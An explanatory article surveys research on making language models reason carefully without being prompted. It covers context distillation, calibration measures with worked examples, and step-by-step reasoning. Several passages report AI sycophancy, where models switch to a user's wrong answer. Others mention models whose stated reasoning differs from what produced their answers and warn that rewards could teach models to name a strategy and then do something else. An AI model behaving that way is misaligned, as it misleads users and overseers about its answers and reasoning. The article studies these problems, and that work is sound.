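# Can language models be trained to reason carefully without being asked to?

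## Prompts, training and default behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. The text a user gives the model is the prompt, and a few extra words in it can change how carefully the model works. Researchers have been studying whether training can make models work carefully without being asked.

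A user asks a model whether a coat is cheaper, more expensive or the same price after a shop raises its price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. The user adds, "I think it might be the same." *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cue to test whether models defer to the user. This prompt contains a task and an opinion, but no instructions on how to reason. A longer version asks the model to work step by step, give a percentage for how sure it is, and disregard the user's opinion. The short prompt might get "the same" in one line, while the longer one is more likely to get the multiplication (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), followed by "cheaper" and a confidence figure. A current model will probably answer this question correctly either way, but on harder questions the two prompts can produce different answers.

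The instruction works because every token the model writes depends on all the text before it. The instruction makes worked steps a more likely continuation, and once the model has written the steps, the answer depends on them too. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set by training, so in a new conversation without it the model is no more likely to write out steps than before. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that "in-context knowledge is transient". Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had already noted in *Learning by Distilling Context* that the gains from instructions and worked examples "disappear when the context tokens are gone".

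A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt contains the task but no instruction about how to think. System prompts make this harder to observe. A system prompt is text that the company running a service places ahead of the user's words, often to add expertise in some field or to enforce safety rules. If it contains "work step by step", the model appears to the user to reason unasked, but it would stop doing so if the system prompt were removed. The company also pays to process that text every time, which is one of the reasons Ye and colleagues give for training its effect into the model's weights.

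### The stages of training

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. *LLM2* (2024), a paper on adding a separate checker to language models, points out that this objective only raises the probability of strings that people wrote and includes no explicit mechanism for telling desirable output from undesirable. Because the training text contains both careful proofs and confidently stated nonsense, a base model learns to continue both.

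All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences between responses, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check that gives 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise. The second method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has produced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning before an answer) without being told to.

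A developer who wants a model to behave by default as it does with the longer coat prompt can try any of these stages. Context distillation is the most direct option, because it trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one.

### Three behaviours, three tests

The longer prompt combined several instructions that need different tests. Step-by-step reasoning appears in the text the model writes, and researchers usually judge it by whether the model gets more answers right. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it can only be measured over many answers. To test resistance to bias, researchers must ask the same question with and without an irrelevant cue and check whether the answer changes. When the cue is the user's opinion and the model agrees with it whether or not it is right, the failure is called sycophancy.

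These traits are logically independent. A model could reason at length about every problem and still report 99% confidence in every answer, right or wrong. A weak model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence is well calibrated. A model that never changes its answer in response to hints may be keeping a wrong one.

Training does not guarantee that a model will learn all the habits of careful reasoning together, because rewarding one may not encourage another, and may even discourage it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward for correct answers is the same whether the model knew the answer or guessed it, and that an honest "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. The model is therefore not penalised for guessing confidently. Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language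 Models* that training on human preferences may discourage models from voicing doubt, since people tend to prefer answers without it. Feng and colleagues likewise trace sycophancy to training that rewards what appeals to human judges.

Experiments support this, though unevenly. Feng and colleagues put objective questions to six models, all of them old by now, with and without a user's wrong suggestion. On questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion, Qwen-2.5-7B switched to the user's wrong answer 38.3% of the time when answering directly and 8.2% when reasoning step by step. Reasoning also helped four of the other models, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse, raising its rate from 8.1% to 17.2%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five reasoning models on questions about images, found no consistent relation between the length of the reasoning and sycophancy in the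 answer.

The link from reasoning to self-knowledge looks no stronger. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey research on metacognition, the monitoring and directing of one's own thinking, and conclude that better reasoning does not automatically improve it. They rely on a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. That study used only digit-manipulation tasks, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is enough to show that better metacognition can't be assumed to follow from better reasoning.

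### Measuring calibration

Steyvers and Peters give the standard illustration: if a model reports 75% confidence on a set of answers, it is well calibrated when 75% of them are correct. Expected calibration error turns this into a number. The researcher sorts answers into groups (bins) by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

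expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), calculated without grouping the answers. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with a stated confidence of 90% and ten with a stated confidence of 60%, and gets six right in each group.

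| Stated confidence | Right | Gap | Squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30 |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.00 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 |

Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is (3.30 + 2.40) ÷ 20 = 0.285.

A well-known flaw of expected calibration error is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. If the same model, with twelve of the twenty questions right, claimed 60% on every question, its error would fall to zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about any model that always states its own average accuracy. A model that says 90% on ten questions and gets nine right, then says 30% on the other ten and gets three right,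 also has twelve right answers and an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence helps show which answers to double-check. The Brier score distinguishes the two cases, at 0.24 for the constant 60% and 0.15 for the model with varied confidence.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is p and the model gives q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and the first term is zero only when q equals p. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts being a proper scoring rule as the Brier score's advantage over expected calibration error. The second term depends on how often the model is right and how well it can separate good answers from bad, so a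 model can improve its Brier score just by getting better at the task. It is safer to read the Brier score alongside both expected calibration error and accuracy.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for correctness alone on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The error seems to have fallen because the model was right more often, not because it got better at telling when it was right. After training, the calibration error and the Brier score both equalled the share of wrong answers, 37%, as they would for a model that gave 100% confidence on every question. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again the share of wrong answers.

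### How much of a prompt's effect survives

To compare training with prompting, it helps to have one figure for how much of the prompt's benefit the model shows once the prompt is gone. The share of the prompt's gain kept is:

(trained model without the prompt − original model without it) ÷ (original model with the prompt − original model without it)

Snell and colleagues call the denominator the in-context margin and the numerator the distillation margin. Suppose a model scores 50% on bare questions and 70% with the prompt. If it still scores 50% on bare questions after training, the share is 0 and none of the prompt's benefit has carried over. If it scores 70%, the share is 1, and the trained model does as well without the prompt as the original did with it. If it scores 75%, the share is 1.25, and training has raised the score more than the prompt did. A negative share means training made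 the model worse on bare questions. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as expected calibration error, because both margins change sign.

On ten language tasks, Snell and colleagues' model scored 9.0 without instructions, 43.4 with them, and 34.7 without them after training (the score measures overlap with a reference answer). Training therefore preserved about 0.75 of the gain from instructions. The low starting score makes this result look slightly better than it is. The prompts without instructions didn't say what the task was, so much of what the model learned in training was the task itself rather than a way of thinking about it.

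Shares above 1 need more careful interpretation. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the effect of a medical system prompt without the prompt. The model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 68.4% without the prompt, 72.2% with it, and 76.7% without it after training. Training therefore added 8.3 points and the prompt added 3.8, which gives a share of about 2.2. That figure is a poor measure of how much of the prompt's effect the model absorbed. The test had only 500 questions, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, and dividing by a gain as small and noisy as the prompt's can produce a large and noisy share. The training questions also came from the same collection as the test, so the model may have learned things about that kind of question that were never in the prompt. When the prompt's own gain is small, the raw scores are a better guide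 than the share.

### Capacity and habit

A capacity is something a model can do when a prompt asks for it, and a habit is something it does unasked. Snell and colleagues compare training to learning to type a friend's phone number, which at first means recalling each digit but after enough repetition takes no thought. The analogy fits their method, in which the trained model often skips the written steps altogether. Most of what follows concerns the opposite habit, stopping to think when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

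There is decent evidence that capable models can reason more carefully than they usually do. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, found that reasoning models most often start building a solution straight away, whereas their successful attempts tend to begin by identifying the features of the problem that matter. The team turned the pattern of successful attempts into written guidance and added it to the prompts for new problems. For the five strongest of fifteen models, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3%, and the gain reached 9.7 points on loosely defined problems such as dilemmas and case analyses. Li and colleagues conclude that these models are capable of useful reasoning steps that they fail to use on their own. That seems broadly right, but the guidance also included information about which approach suits which type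 of problem, and some of the gain may come from that.

There is a similar gap between the confidence models state and how they act. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gradually raised the penalty for wrong answers, which should make a model decline more of the questions it is unsure of. The quality of the models' stated confidence held steady as the penalty rose, but they did not use it to decide when to abstain. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) gave a similar decision to an outside controller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimates its chances of success before and after each attempt, and the controller uses these estimates to decide whether to stop or try again. The procedure does not change the model's weights, and the paper credits it with activating reasoning ability the model already had.

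Some models, though, may lack the ability to reason carefully, not just the habit. The guidance that helped Li and colleagues' strongest models made little difference to the middle five and lowered the scores of the weakest five by 3.6 points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan with several phases while also solving the problem is demanding, and that small models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan. Making the same plan a default would probably not help such a model unless the training also built the capacity to carry it out.

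## Three views on where careful reasoning should come from

A developer can try to make a model reason carefully after pretraining, during pretraining, or when someone uses it. Researchers have argued for each approach, though hardly any think the others are useless, and several of the papers below recommend a mixture. The choice affects how developers spend money. Those who think later training can instil good habits will pay for better rewards and example responses, those who think the habits have to come from pretraining will pay for different text, and those who would leave the matter to the user will pay for better prompts and controls.

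### Train it after pretraining

The practical argument for training models to reason carefully is that it helps all users, most of whom never write a careful prompt. A user who asks whether the coat got cheaper doesn't think to request a confidence figure, and the users who most need to hear that an answer is doubtful are probably the least likely to know they can ask. The habit may also take fairly little training, if a capable model mostly has to learn when to do things it can already do.

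A fuller version of the argument starts from how skilled people think. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.8 to find the effect of a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut is a cognitive skill. Noticing that the answer "the same price" came to mind quickly, and stopping to multiply, is a metacognitive skill, and most of it lies in remembering to stop at the right moment. People pick up many habits like this, which become so automatic with practice that people no longer notice them and seldom write them down.

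That is a problem for a system that learns from text. A model can learn grammar from every sentence and sound reasoning from much published argument, but a finished proof or article rarely records when its author felt unsure, went back and tried something else. If this is right, pretraining teaches models the results of careful thinking much better than how to manage the thinking itself, which would help explain why models that know so much still make mistakes a careful person would catch.

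Supporters expect two benefits from training these skills directly. A model that checks itself at the right moments should catch more of its own errors. It should also be less sycophantic, because checking where an answer came from would sometimes reveal that its only support was the user's opinion. Supporters think both benefits matter most in long research tasks, where nobody has time to verify every step and a plausible wrong answer can do more harm than an obvious failure.

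To measure how far models fall short of people, Li and colleagues drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. Some are properties that valid reasoning maintains throughout, such as logical coherence. Others are ways of organising knowledge (by cause, by time, by hierarchy) or operations such as verifying and backtracking. Five are metacognitive controls: awareness of what one knows, awareness of the situation, choosing a strategy, managing goals, and evaluating progress. The team looked for these elements in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models, and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud on 30 problems that the models also worked on.

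The models showed nearly every element at some point, but they differed from people in when they used the elements and how they checked the results. When people went wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and contained more remarks about what they did and didn't know. The models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent, so a reader would find the errors harder to notice. On loosely defined problems, both people and models used fewer elements, but self-monitoring increased in people's transcripts and decreased in the models' traces.

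Thirty problems is a small sample for comparing models with people. Speech and chains of thought also differ as records, because a person thinking aloud leaves a lot out, while training has shaped a reasoning model's trace to lead to correct answers. A calm tone in a failing trace might be partly a matter of style. Even so, the finding about coherent failure fits the complaint that models rarely notice when they are going wrong.

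Li and colleagues wrote prompt guidance to supply the missing organisation. For dilemmas, they instructed the model to identify the conflicting positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and follow each one through. The strongest models gained 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas, about twice their gain on loosely defined problems as a whole. Weaker models lost accuracy with the guidance. Supporters of post-training can cite both results, since the gains suggest that strong models have the ability and the losses suggest that a long instruction is a clumsy way to bring it out. A trained routine might interfere less, though nobody has shown that for this guidance.

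There is also some reason to think that researchers have hardly tried. Li and colleagues reviewed 1,598 papers on model reasoning and found that 46% studied sequential organisation, such as working step by step, while few studied self-awareness or goal management.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) gives a structural reason why ordinary training may miss these skills. It distinguishes strategies for solving a problem from strategies for managing those strategies. In one example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. She could follow the rule "trust your own judgement" or "trust people who know more", and she needs a way to choose between them. In the paper's account, metacognition finds the information a strategy needs, settles conflicts between strategies, and checks whether the result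 is plausible.

Training usually scores only the output, so a model can earn a high score with a poor strategy whose output happens to please the judge. Johnson and colleagues think such a model would imitate a wise person's decisions without being wise. They suggest that developers either train a model first to pick the right strategy and then to carry it out, or ask for both a strategy and an answer and reward the model only when both are correct. Suppose a medical question has no safe answer without a certain test result. Under the combined reward, a model would earn nothing for a lucky diagnosis, or for correctly saying it should ask for the result and then guessing anyway.

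This proposal comes from an opinion article, and no experiment has tested it yet. Rewarding models for naming the right strategy might also teach them to name it and do something else, and requiring a correct answer would catch only some of those cases. Johnson and colleagues partly recognise this weakness, citing evidence that models' explanations of their reasoning can differ from what produced the answer.

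Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument about how agents, which are systems built around a language model that use tools and memory to carry out tasks, should acquire new skills. In most self-improving agents, people have fixed the learning procedure in advance, which Liu and van der Schaar call extrinsic metacognition. STaR, for example, has a model attempt problems and then fine-tunes it on the traces that led to correct answers, but its designers choose the problems and the method. They call metacognition intrinsic when the agent itself assesses what it can do, decides what to practise and judges whether the practice is working.

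They expect a fixed procedure to fail when it depends on known correct answers and is applied to work that nobody can check. They also expect that a procedure can stop suiting an agent as the agent improves, for instance once it has become better at solving tasks than at judging its own solutions. Their most encouraging example is Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that tracks its own abilities and picks its next task accordingly. Voyager did better than versions that followed outside guidance, including one that followed a curriculum designed by experts.

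That is some evidence for letting an agent direct its own practice, but it doesn't quite support post-training. Voyager stores its skills as Python functions in a library outside the model's weights, so an agent can have intrinsic metacognition in this sense without changing the model. The argument is also about learning over many tasks, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether a model checks a single answer. A procedure designed around today's model may suit a better model less well, and this is the part of the argument that carries over.

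One objection to this programme is that better metacognition would leave in place the rewards that encourage sycophancy, and might even help a model work out what will please. Supporters reply that models will increasingly do paid work in which the buyer needs correct answers more than compliments, and that a habit of checking learned there should carry over to other settings. This reply seems only partly convincing, because developers will keep training the same models for conversation, so the incentive to please will remain. The improvement could be large in programming, where tests expose mistakes, but slight in conversation.

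Supporters also admit that better self-checking would make models more capable in general, and so could bring dangerous systems sooner. It wouldn't give a model good aims either, and a model with bad aims would pursue them more consistently. Supporters still favour the work because they think more reliable models are worth some acceleration, though they say this is a guess.

### Build it into pretraining

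On the pretraining view, post-training comes too late to create the habits developers want. Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for going back to repair a doubtful step if the model never does so in the responses it writes during training.

Training can make an uncommon habit common, but it has almost nothing to reinforce when the habit hardly ever appears. Suppose a base model corrects its own steps in a fraction p of its responses, and developers sample n responses to each question. The chance that at least one response contains a correction is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 samples, that is about 15% if the model corrects itself in one response in a hundred, and about 0.16% if it does so in one in ten thousand. Some experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning has so far mostly selected among habits that base models already had.

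Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because developers supply the responses. Someone who holds the pretraining view can answer that a modest set of examples soon teaches a model to write "wait" and "let me check", but that learning which steps need checking may take far more examples, across far more subjects, than anyone puts into post-training.

If published text contains too little of this behaviour, the remedy is to change the training text. Recordings of skilled people thinking aloud while they work, matched to their notes, would supply some of what finished articles leave out. Li and colleagues used 1,346 transcripts, a tiny amount for pretraining, and recording enough would be expensive. Among their more speculative ideas, Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could attach information about reliability to the training data, such as a source's past accuracy or expertise,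 and lower a source's rating when its claims repeatedly turn out wrong. These tags might help a base model tell careful proofs from confident nonsense.

The most obvious objection to the pretraining view is that each experiment with different pretraining text is slow and expensive. Few organisations can run one at full scale, and a developer who finds a bad habit after release can hardly start again. Selection may also be less limiting than it sounds, because many complex skills consist of simple ones in the right order. A procedure that only promotes and combines existing habits could therefore still produce something that the base model almost never did. Supporters of the pretraining view can accept this and still argue that the combination will be easier to find when the parts are common.

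A deeper objection also applies to post-training. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people's metacognitive abilities are mostly innate and that experience supplies the particular rules of thumb. If the same holds for language models, perhaps no amount of training would be enough for current ones, just as talking to a squirrel will never teach it to speak. While a language model computes each token, its later layers send nothing back to its earlier ones, which Johnson and colleagues think may be a poor design for reflecting on one's own thoughts.

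They put this forward as a possibility. A chain of thought does give the model indirect feedback, since it can write down a doubt and every later token can depend on it. It is hard to settle by argument whether that is enough. But models show nearly all of Li and colleagues' 28 elements at least sometimes, which makes it harder to believe that the architecture rules out metacognition.

### Leave it to prompts, settings and scaffolds

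Other researchers and engineers would rather control careful reasoning through prompts. A person can read a prompt, change it the same day and remove it when it does harm, whereas a habit in the weights is harder to inspect and takes more training to remove. Careful reasoning also takes time and money, and the person paying may be the best judge of when it is worthwhile.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, tried to measure when it is. They compared models with and without reasoning in 151 runs over seven tests. Their efficiency score divides the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the number of times more tokens the reasoning model generated:

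efficiency score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A gain of five points of accuracy for five times the tokens scores 1, which Wani and colleagues treat as breaking even. This threshold is a convention, and they say users can change it. A hospital, for example, would presumably be willing to use more tokens to gain a point of accuracy than a company that sorts its mail with a model.

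Task type predicted the score better than task difficulty did. Reasoning scored highest on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), and on average it also passed the break-even mark on programming and on following detailed instructions. It scored poorly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Wani and colleagues explain this by saying that extra thinking can't recover a fact the model doesn't have, whereas in mathematics each step constrains the next. Some tests also leave little room for improvement because the model already does well without reasoning.

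Reasoning accounted for most of the bill. In the median run with reasoning, thinking tokens made up 94.7% of the total cost.

These figures matter for defaults because current models differ in how they let users control reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 lets users turn thinking on or off in the same set of weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro offer effort levels such as medium, high, extra high and maximum. Wani and colleagues had no non-reasoning version of Google's Gemini models to test, so they compared Gemini with the best non-reasoning model from any developer. The table shows what some models gained when the user raised the setting. The token figures follow from the accuracy changes and efficiency scores that Wani and colleagues report.

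| Model | Test | Change of setting | Accuracy, in points | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | medium to extra high | +2.3 | about 2.3 times as many |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | medium to extra high | +1.5 | about 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to extra high | −0.5 | about 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to extra high | +0.3 | about 1.7 times |
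| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to maximum | −1.7 | about 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | high to maximum | +2.4 | about 1.6 times |

The two declines that Wani and colleagues take as signs of overthinking may just be noise, since GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and a fall of 1.7 points is only three or four of them. It is safer to say that the extra tokens often brought little gain for their number. In four of the six rows, the step up to the higher setting scored well below the break-even mark of 1. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, at 1.02, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, at 1.53. The team also reports that open models cost 2 to 26 times less to run on one's own hardware than through a cloud service. That estimate deserves more caution than the token counts, because it assumes a heavily used machine and the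 team works for Lenovo, which sells servers.

An effort setting still depends on training. The user decides how much the model thinks, but the model uses reasoning habits that developers have already trained. If a model checks its work poorly, a higher setting will produce more of the same poor checking.

Reasoning can also make a response worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Fails* using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. They told each model to reason step by step first and then scored only its final answer. Thirteen of 14 models met fewer requirements. Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while the one exception, Mixtral-8x7B, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, where the requirements depend on one another, every model did worse.

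The team read the responses and found that reasoning helped with formats, such as valid structured data, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and lost track of a simple rule, or when it added a helpful remark that broke one. For example, a model asked to write only in a foreign language might add an explanation in English. The team also measured attention, the weights by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and found that after reasoning the models gave less attention to the parts of the prompt that stated the requirements. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a long chain of thought adds many other tokens to draw on.

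This is good evidence against telling every model to reason before every task, but weaker evidence against training models to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its trained thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a trained reasoning model, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the same developer's ordinary model. These losses are small, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost just as little when a prompt told it to reason, so a model's general strength may matter more than whether its reasoning came from training or a prompt. All the models are old now. In Wani and colleagues' newer sample, reasoning on average helped more than it hurt on IFBench, another test of instruction following. The tests and models differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the harm may well have shrunk.

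More elaborate prompts have had mixed results too. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) turned the psychologist Ann Brown's theory of self-regulation into a three-phase prompt in which the model plans, monitors its work, and evaluates the result. They tested the prompt on Llama-3 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen3 had been trained in long reasoning.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3 scored 80.71% when it answered directly, 77.98% when prompted to think step by step, and 69.55% with the three phases. Qwen3 scored 91.72% directly and 91.65% with the phases, so the phases barely changed its accuracy. On CorrectBench, which tests finding and fixing errors, the phases raised Llama-3's score from 52.91% to 68.14%, but a plain instruction to work step by step raised it to 75.02%. Going by accuracy alone, it's hard to see what the psychological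 theory added for Llama-3 on these two tests.

The case for the three phases rests more on what Qwen3 did after a mistake. Volunteers compared 580 pairs of its responses without knowing which prompt had produced them. With the three phases, Qwen3 improved its answer in 12 of the 24 cases where it had gone wrong, compared with 7 of 43 with the other prompts. The difference is large, but the counts are small. The volunteers also found the three-phase responses more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons, excluding ties. Some of that trust was probably a response to the appearance of care, since Qwen3's accuracy was about the same either way on GSM8K, one of the two sources of the questions. The team also capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off much of Qwen3's reasoning on harder problems.

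Elenjical and colleagues acknowledge that prompting alone has limited power to make a model self-regulating, and they leave training to future work. Their result for Llama-3 is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings about weaker models and guidance. In both studies, a complicated prompt hurt the models that most needed help.

A scaffold is a program around the model that calls it several times and controls how each output is used. It can do some of this work in place of a single prompt. Johnson and colleagues list many kinds. Some sample several chains of reasoning and compare them, some let the model branch and backtrack, and some add a second module that evaluates proposed answers. One system splits the work between a "thinker" that writes a private monologue and a "talker" that uses it to address the user. Simple prompts count as well. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" can lead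 it to mention errors and biases it had passed over.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, give a reason why models need some outside machinery whatever they have learned. On their account, a low confidence estimate becomes metacognition only when it changes what happens next, for instance by making the system look something up, hold back an answer or pass the question to a person. What people do with the signal depends on how the interface shows it, where it enters the work and who is answerable for the outcome. Ji and colleagues object to treating self-monitoring as an extra that developers add afterwards, so they are not arguing for leaving models as they are. They also note that self-correction is still fragile and often depends on prompts, outside checkers or scaffolds.

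If careful reasoning is left to the user, someone or something still has to decide when to use it. Most users won't ask for it, and letting the model decide hasn't worked reliably. In one experiment, Elenjical and colleagues had the same model first label each question "fast" or "slow", and gave only the slow ones the three-phase prompt. Llama-3 scored 57.34% on CorrectBench this way, down from 68.14% when every question got the three-phase prompt. The team suspects that the model judged questions by superficial features and mistook short ones for easy ones.

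The mitigation tests in *When Thinking Fails* showed a similar difficulty. When Llama3-8B-Instruct could choose whether to reason, it scored 59.0% on IFEval, the same as with reasoning on every prompt. A separate classifier, trained to predict when reasoning would help, raised the score to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. Ten of the 13 models in the results table scored lower with the classifier than without reasoning. Models were much better at choosing when to reason on ComplexBench, where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recovered all ten points it had lost with reasoning.

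Defenders of outside control can fairly reply that careful behaviour doesn't depend on careful users, because the company offering a service can write the prompt and choose the effort setting for everyone. It can also run its own tests and turn reasoning off where it doesn't help. This works best for a narrow service that handles one kind of question. A general assistant gets arithmetic, gossip and medical worries from the same person, and a fixed setting will be wrong for some of them. Liu and van der Schaar's worry also applies here, since a scaffold that compensates for one model's weaknesses may limit the next model.

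### The questions of fact between them

Part of the disagreement is about who should pay for careful reasoning and who should control it. No experiment will settle that, but researchers can test much of the rest.

One question is how much of a prompt's benefit training can preserve, especially on tasks unlike those in training. An instruction can go in front of any question. If a trained habit appears only on questions that resemble its training data, prompts keep an advantage even when the habit works well on those questions.

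The case for pretraining depends on what base models do before post-training. If they already sometimes check and repair their work, post-training has that habit to strengthen. A stronger test would be whether post-training can produce a useful habit that the base model never showed, no matter how many times researchers sampled it.

The argument for metacognition as a general skill depends on the assumption that a model that learns to check its mathematics will also get better at noticing when it is unsure or is only agreeing with the user. If each habit needs separate training, the programme becomes slower and more expensive, and a prompt that covers several habits at once becomes more attractive.

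Researchers don't yet know whether a model can learn to tell which problems need long thought. The trials so far used small models, or relied on prompts without training for that decision. A model that could make this decision well could reason carefully by default without using too much compute, which would remove much of the reason for effort settings.

Finally, a trained habit has to last. A prompt stays in place when developers train a model further, but a habit may not. This later training often rewards responses that people like. Does a habit of checking survive it, or does the old incentive to please weaken the habit?

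## Step-by-step reasoning: from instruction to habit

Working step by step is the clearest case of a prompted behaviour that training has turned into a default. In early 2022, language models tended to answer a word problem with just a number unless the prompt led them to work through it first. By 2025, some models were writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answered, and researchers had begun to study how to limit it.

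### Reasoning on request

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples before each question. The examples included the steps between question and answer, which earlier prompts of this kind had left out, and the model followed the pattern by writing out its own steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was slightly lower, at 55%, from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with a separate checker.

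The gain depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problem. Writing out steps lowered the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model's score on GSM8K from 3.2% to 1.6%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the steps on problems that needed a single operation, but the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, whose problems need several.

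A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples weren't necessary. They began the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

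Kojima and colleagues measured these gains against a prompt that ended with words such as "The answer is", which left the model no room to write any steps. Later studies often compare against what the model writes by default, and this change explains part of the apparent decline in the value of step-by-step prompts.

### Why written steps help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. To answer the coat question in one word, it has to do the multiplication and compare the result with 1 before it writes anything. If it writes the product first, only the comparison is left. The model can use each written step to compute the next, so a problem with ten steps gets more computation than one with two.

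Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations on PaLM and LaMDA. To test whether the model only needs more tokens, whatever they contain, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation for the problem. It did about as well as with no steps. To test whether the worked examples merely remind the model of relevant knowledge, they had it give the answer before the reasoning, and again saw little or no gain. The results suggest that the content of the steps matters and that they have to come before the answer. The dots result applies only to models that had no practice with dots, and training might have taught them to make some use of the extra tokens.

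Writing only an equation helped on simple problems but not much on GSM8K, where translating the words into an equation is often the hard part. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points at ping pong in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25, confusing minutes with points, and then got the sum wrong. When it wrote out the reasoning in words, it found that he scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total.

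The steps a model writes aren't always the ones that produce its answer, but in these experiments the two mostly agreed. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found that 48 had sound reasoning. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were right except for a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding.

### Training on successful reasoning

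The next step was to make a model write this reasoning without the examples. Having people write thousands of solutions for it to imitate is expensive, so in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), Zelikman and colleagues had the model produce its own training data.

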